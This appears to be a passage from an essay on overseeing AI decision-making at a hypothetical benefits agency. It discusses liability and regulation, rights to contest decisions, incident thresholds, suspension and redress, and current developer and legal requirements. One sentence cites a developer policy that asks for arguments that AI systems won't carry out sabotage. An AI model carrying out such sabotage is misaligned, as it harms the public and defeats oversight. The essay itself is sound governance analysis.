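Expected harm gives the best arrangement here because it accounts for severity and lets the agency keep part of a policy. But the agency needs every number in the first table to calculate it, and is least likely to have good numbers for rare disasters. The agency could also use the total to justify leaving a small group's errors uncorrected. So it makes sense to ban the few actions that could do grave harm, use expected harm to decide most of the rest, and let everyone appeal regardless of the total.

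### Rules in advance and judgment afterwards

Economists have studied a similar choice between regulating safety in advance and relying on lawsuits after harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice on four considerations. Lawsuits have the advantage when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does. They can also be cheaper to administer, because they are needed only when someone is harmed. Regulation has the advantage when the people responsible couldn't pay for all the harm, or when victims often don't sue.

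Compensation gives the benefits agency too little reason to prevent mistakes when many victims don't complain. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant £500, and the agency compensates only the one in ten who appeal. The average mistake then costs the agency £50, so it has no financial reason to spend £80 preventing one. Inability to pay is a bigger problem for the developers of the most powerful models. A company worth £5 billion that caused £100 billion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it.

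Sometimes a public agency profits from its mistakes, so it has no financial reason to correct them. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay by the law professor Aziz Huq, describes Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims from 2013 to 2015. State law imposed large penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. A later investigation found that about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the algorithm made alone were wrong, which is about 34,000 false accusations.

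Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. Regulators know too little about particular risks, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when the victim may not sue or the defendant may not be able to pay. The same reasoning supports combining whole-policy review with appeals, although an appeal that only reverses a refusal puts less pressure on the agency than a lawsuit for damages would.

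*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. A legislature can settle a question in advance with a rule, such as "study grants are not income", or write a vaguer standard, such as "count money reasonably available for living costs", and leave the details to whoever decides the case. A rule generally costs more to write but less to apply. If writing one costs F and it saves s on each case, it pays for itself after F ÷ s cases. Suppose the agency spends £60,000 working out how to treat study grants, and the rule saves £5 of staff time per claim. It breaks even after 12,000 claims, so it is clearly worthwhile for 60,000 students. A similar rule for chess prizes wouldn't be worthwhile, because so few claimants live on them.

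AI weakens this argument a little, because an agent can apply a vague standard cheaply. But claimants still need to predict the decision, and the official who hears an appeal still has to work out whether the agent decided correctly.

### Challenging the decision or the system

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a human decide. He considers whether such a right would improve accuracy, let people take part and hear reasons, correct defects in how machines reach decisions, or benefit society, and finds none of these enough to justify it. He doubts that scattered people who depend on the state can use individual rights to fix a fault in a whole system. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry.

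In the Psyche essay, Huq proposes enforcing this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. One reason is that wealthier and more confident people are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have been wronged. Another is that human reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 200 of whom the agent wrongly refused, and reviewers get 80% of appeals right. They correct 160 wrong refusals but also award benefits to 160 people who don't qualify, so the number of errors stays at 200.

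That arithmetic is less damaging to appeals than it looks, because paying someone by mistake usually does less harm than leaving someone else without rent. Huq's own figures from Michigan also support some human involvement. When people worked with MiDAS, about 44% of fraud findings were false, which he compares to flipping a coin. That is terrible, but 85% is much worse. (The two groups of cases may have differed, so people may not deserve all the credit.)

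Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the whole system. They point to the long American tradition of due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before it takes something from them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds the practical reason that one challenge can uncover an error affecting many people, as Carney's rulings on Robodebt did.

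*The Litigation Solution* argues against system-wide regulation on the grounds that regulators can't define bias objectively in advance or remove it without sacrificing accuracy, privacy or innovation. It would have courts deal with discrimination after it happens. The difficulty of defining bias is a fair reason not to require one mathematical definition of fairness everywhere. But a woman who misses a shortlist because of a small statistical bias has no evidence to show a court, so relying only on lawsuits would leave her without a remedy.

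Lawsuits on behalf of a whole group could help her. In *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq recommends combining regulation in advance with group lawsuits afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) explains why AI can make such cases easier or harder to bring. If one model replaces many human decision-makers, everyone it harms may be able to point to the same fault. If a chatbot replaces a web page that told everyone the same thing, each customer may have a different conversation, so a court may refuse to hear their claims together.

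### A combined procedure

The agency should first judge the whole policy and record the assumptions behind its verdict. The record can cover the five points Reynolds uses to compare studies, from the kind of system to the period. It might read: "This version of the agent with its June instructions; renewals and new claims in English; monitor running, and no caseworker checking more than 40 cases a day; at most 12 serious mistakes a year; valid until next June or the next change of model." A serious mistake here is one that could make somebody lose their home.

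If claims start arriving in Polish, the verdict on the policy doesn't cover them, though their arrival doesn't prove that the policy is bad. The agency bears the burden of proof at this stage because it chose the policy and has the evidence. Reynolds would have evaluators mark a claim "unresolved" when the evidence is missing or too imprecise. If the agency can't yet show that the agent is good enough at disability claims, caseworkers should keep deciding them.

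Some individual actions need their own limits, even when a policy performs well on average. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that decision-makers should not presume that an accurate rule suits a particular person. They argue that the more harm a decision could do, the more the decision-maker should do to rule out that the person is an exception. When the risk is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and allow the harm only if confident enough that this is wrong. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because the sentencer must consider the individual offender and crime.

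At the benefits agency, a caseworker must therefore have good grounds for a refusal that could lead to an eviction before it takes effect. The family doesn't have to prove that the agent was wrong. The agent's confidence scores are a poor substitute for the caseworker's check, since the agent may give high scores to wrong decisions about people its training data left out.

The agency should also decide in advance which incidents will reopen the verdict. These should include any event that contradicts a written assumption, such as the monitor being off for a day, and an unusually high number of serious mistakes in a month. Suppose the agency approved the policy expecting 12 serious mistakes a year, or one a month. If that rate is right, four or more will still occur by chance in about 1.9% of months, so a threshold of four has roughly a one in five chance of causing at least one false alarm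 over a year. A threshold of five cuts that to about 4%. But if the true rate has risen to three a month, the agency will detect the rise in 35% of months with a threshold of four and in only 18% with a threshold of five. Four seems the better choice, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation, while a missed rise could result in several families losing their homes.

Anyone should be able to reopen the verdict on a policy by showing that an incident has crossed a threshold, without also having to prove that the policy is unacceptable. The agency then has to find the cause, for instance by replaying transcripts, and show that its original case still holds.

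While the agency investigates, it should try narrowing the policy before suspending it. If the fault concerns study grants, caseworkers can take over student claims while the agent keeps processing renewals. The agency should have to show that the fault is confined to the part it suspended, and widen the suspension if it can't show this within, say, five days. If the possible harm is grave and nobody knows the cause, the agency should instead stop the agent first, then restart the parts it can show to be safe. California's DMV did something similar when it stopped Cruise's driverless taxis but let the company keep testing with a safety driver.

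People should get redress even when the policy stands. A claimant should only have to ask for another decision, and the agency should have to justify refusing the claim. If an appeal reveals a fault that could affect others, the agency should look for the other people affected without waiting for them to complain. This is easier with an AI system than with a hundred caseworkers, because the agency can correct the instructions about grants, rerun all 60,000 student claims, and send any claims whose outcome changes to a person.

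Sometimes nobody can tell which people a system harmed. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* imagines a brokerage firm whose chatbot steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. A fair chatbot would have recommended these products to 4,000 people, but this one recommended them to 5,000. Its answers are partly random, so the extra 1,000 can't be identified. If each of them lost £1,000, a court could divide the total loss equally among all 5,000 customers and award each £200. The firm would pay for all the harm it did, but no victim would recover everything, and 4,000 people would get money for a loss they didn't suffer. American courts have been reluctant to award damages this way. Dividing damages this way is a reasonable last resort for a biased shortlist, but the benefits agency can usually decide the claim again and pay the right person in full.

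### Cost, privacy and vivid cases

A large agency can afford this procedure. Auditing 2,000 random claims a month at ten minutes each takes 4,000 hours a year, and checking the 10,000 proposed housing refusals takes about 1,700. At £30 an hour, the total is around £170,000. Based on the earlier figures, the housing checks alone prevent losses of about £9 million.

A charity that uses the same agent for 500 grant applications a year would also have to pay for tests and a written case, but it has far fewer decisions to spread the cost over. It could use the agency's results, but its applicants and rules may be different. It would be cheaper to have the agent draft the decisions and a person make all 500, which would take 250 hours at half an hour each. The charity would then need much less evidence about the agent, though it would still have to make sure that people don't simply approve whatever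 the agent drafts.

Privacy is harder to protect because redress depends on records. The agency could keep identifiable transcripts for as long as people can appeal, and only totals after that. But then it couldn't find the victims of a fault discovered three years later. Keeping everything longer would help those people but put millions of others at risk of having their medical and financial details leaked. The right period depends on how long faults usually take to surface, which the operators of a new system won't yet know.

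Critics could also worry that incident triggers give too much power to a dramatic story. Public pressure can end a useful system. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to look, which found far fewer. Written thresholds provide some protection, because one shocking eviction leads to an investigation and officials can point to the conditions they had agreed would justify further action.

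The same thresholds can also make officials complacent. If the limit is four serious mistakes a month, they may treat three as acceptable. This is a good reason to investigate the cause of every serious mistake, even if only some reopen the verdict. Someone outside the agency should count the mistakes, since the agency looks better when the count is low.

### What developers and laws require now

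Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already includes versions of several of these steps. Its industry-wide recommendations put the burden of proof on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that, for instance, their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't commit to following all the recommendations if its competitors don't.

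Anthropic must also report departures from the safeguards it described and discuss whether decisions to start using certain models internally between risk reports still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Neither trigger depends on the number of incidents, so the company has more freedom than the benefits agency would to decide that an incident doesn't change its verdict. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

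The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 set firm deadlines for reporting incidents to officials. Reporting is useful, but it is a smaller commitment than agreeing in advance that certain kinds of incident will reopen the decision to release.

The GDPR gives many Europeans a way to contest decisions made solely by a machine. In the United States, according to Lawfare, the Constitution requires many government decisions to be open to challenge, and people must get a notice they can understand. *Contestability and Law* quotes guidance from 2024 in which the White House told federal agencies to provide, where practicable, "timely human consideration" when someone contests an AI system's negative effects on them. These protections mostly help the person who complains. The agency may have to impose on itself a duty to find everyone else with the same problem. Such a duty could have ended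 Robodebt in 2017.
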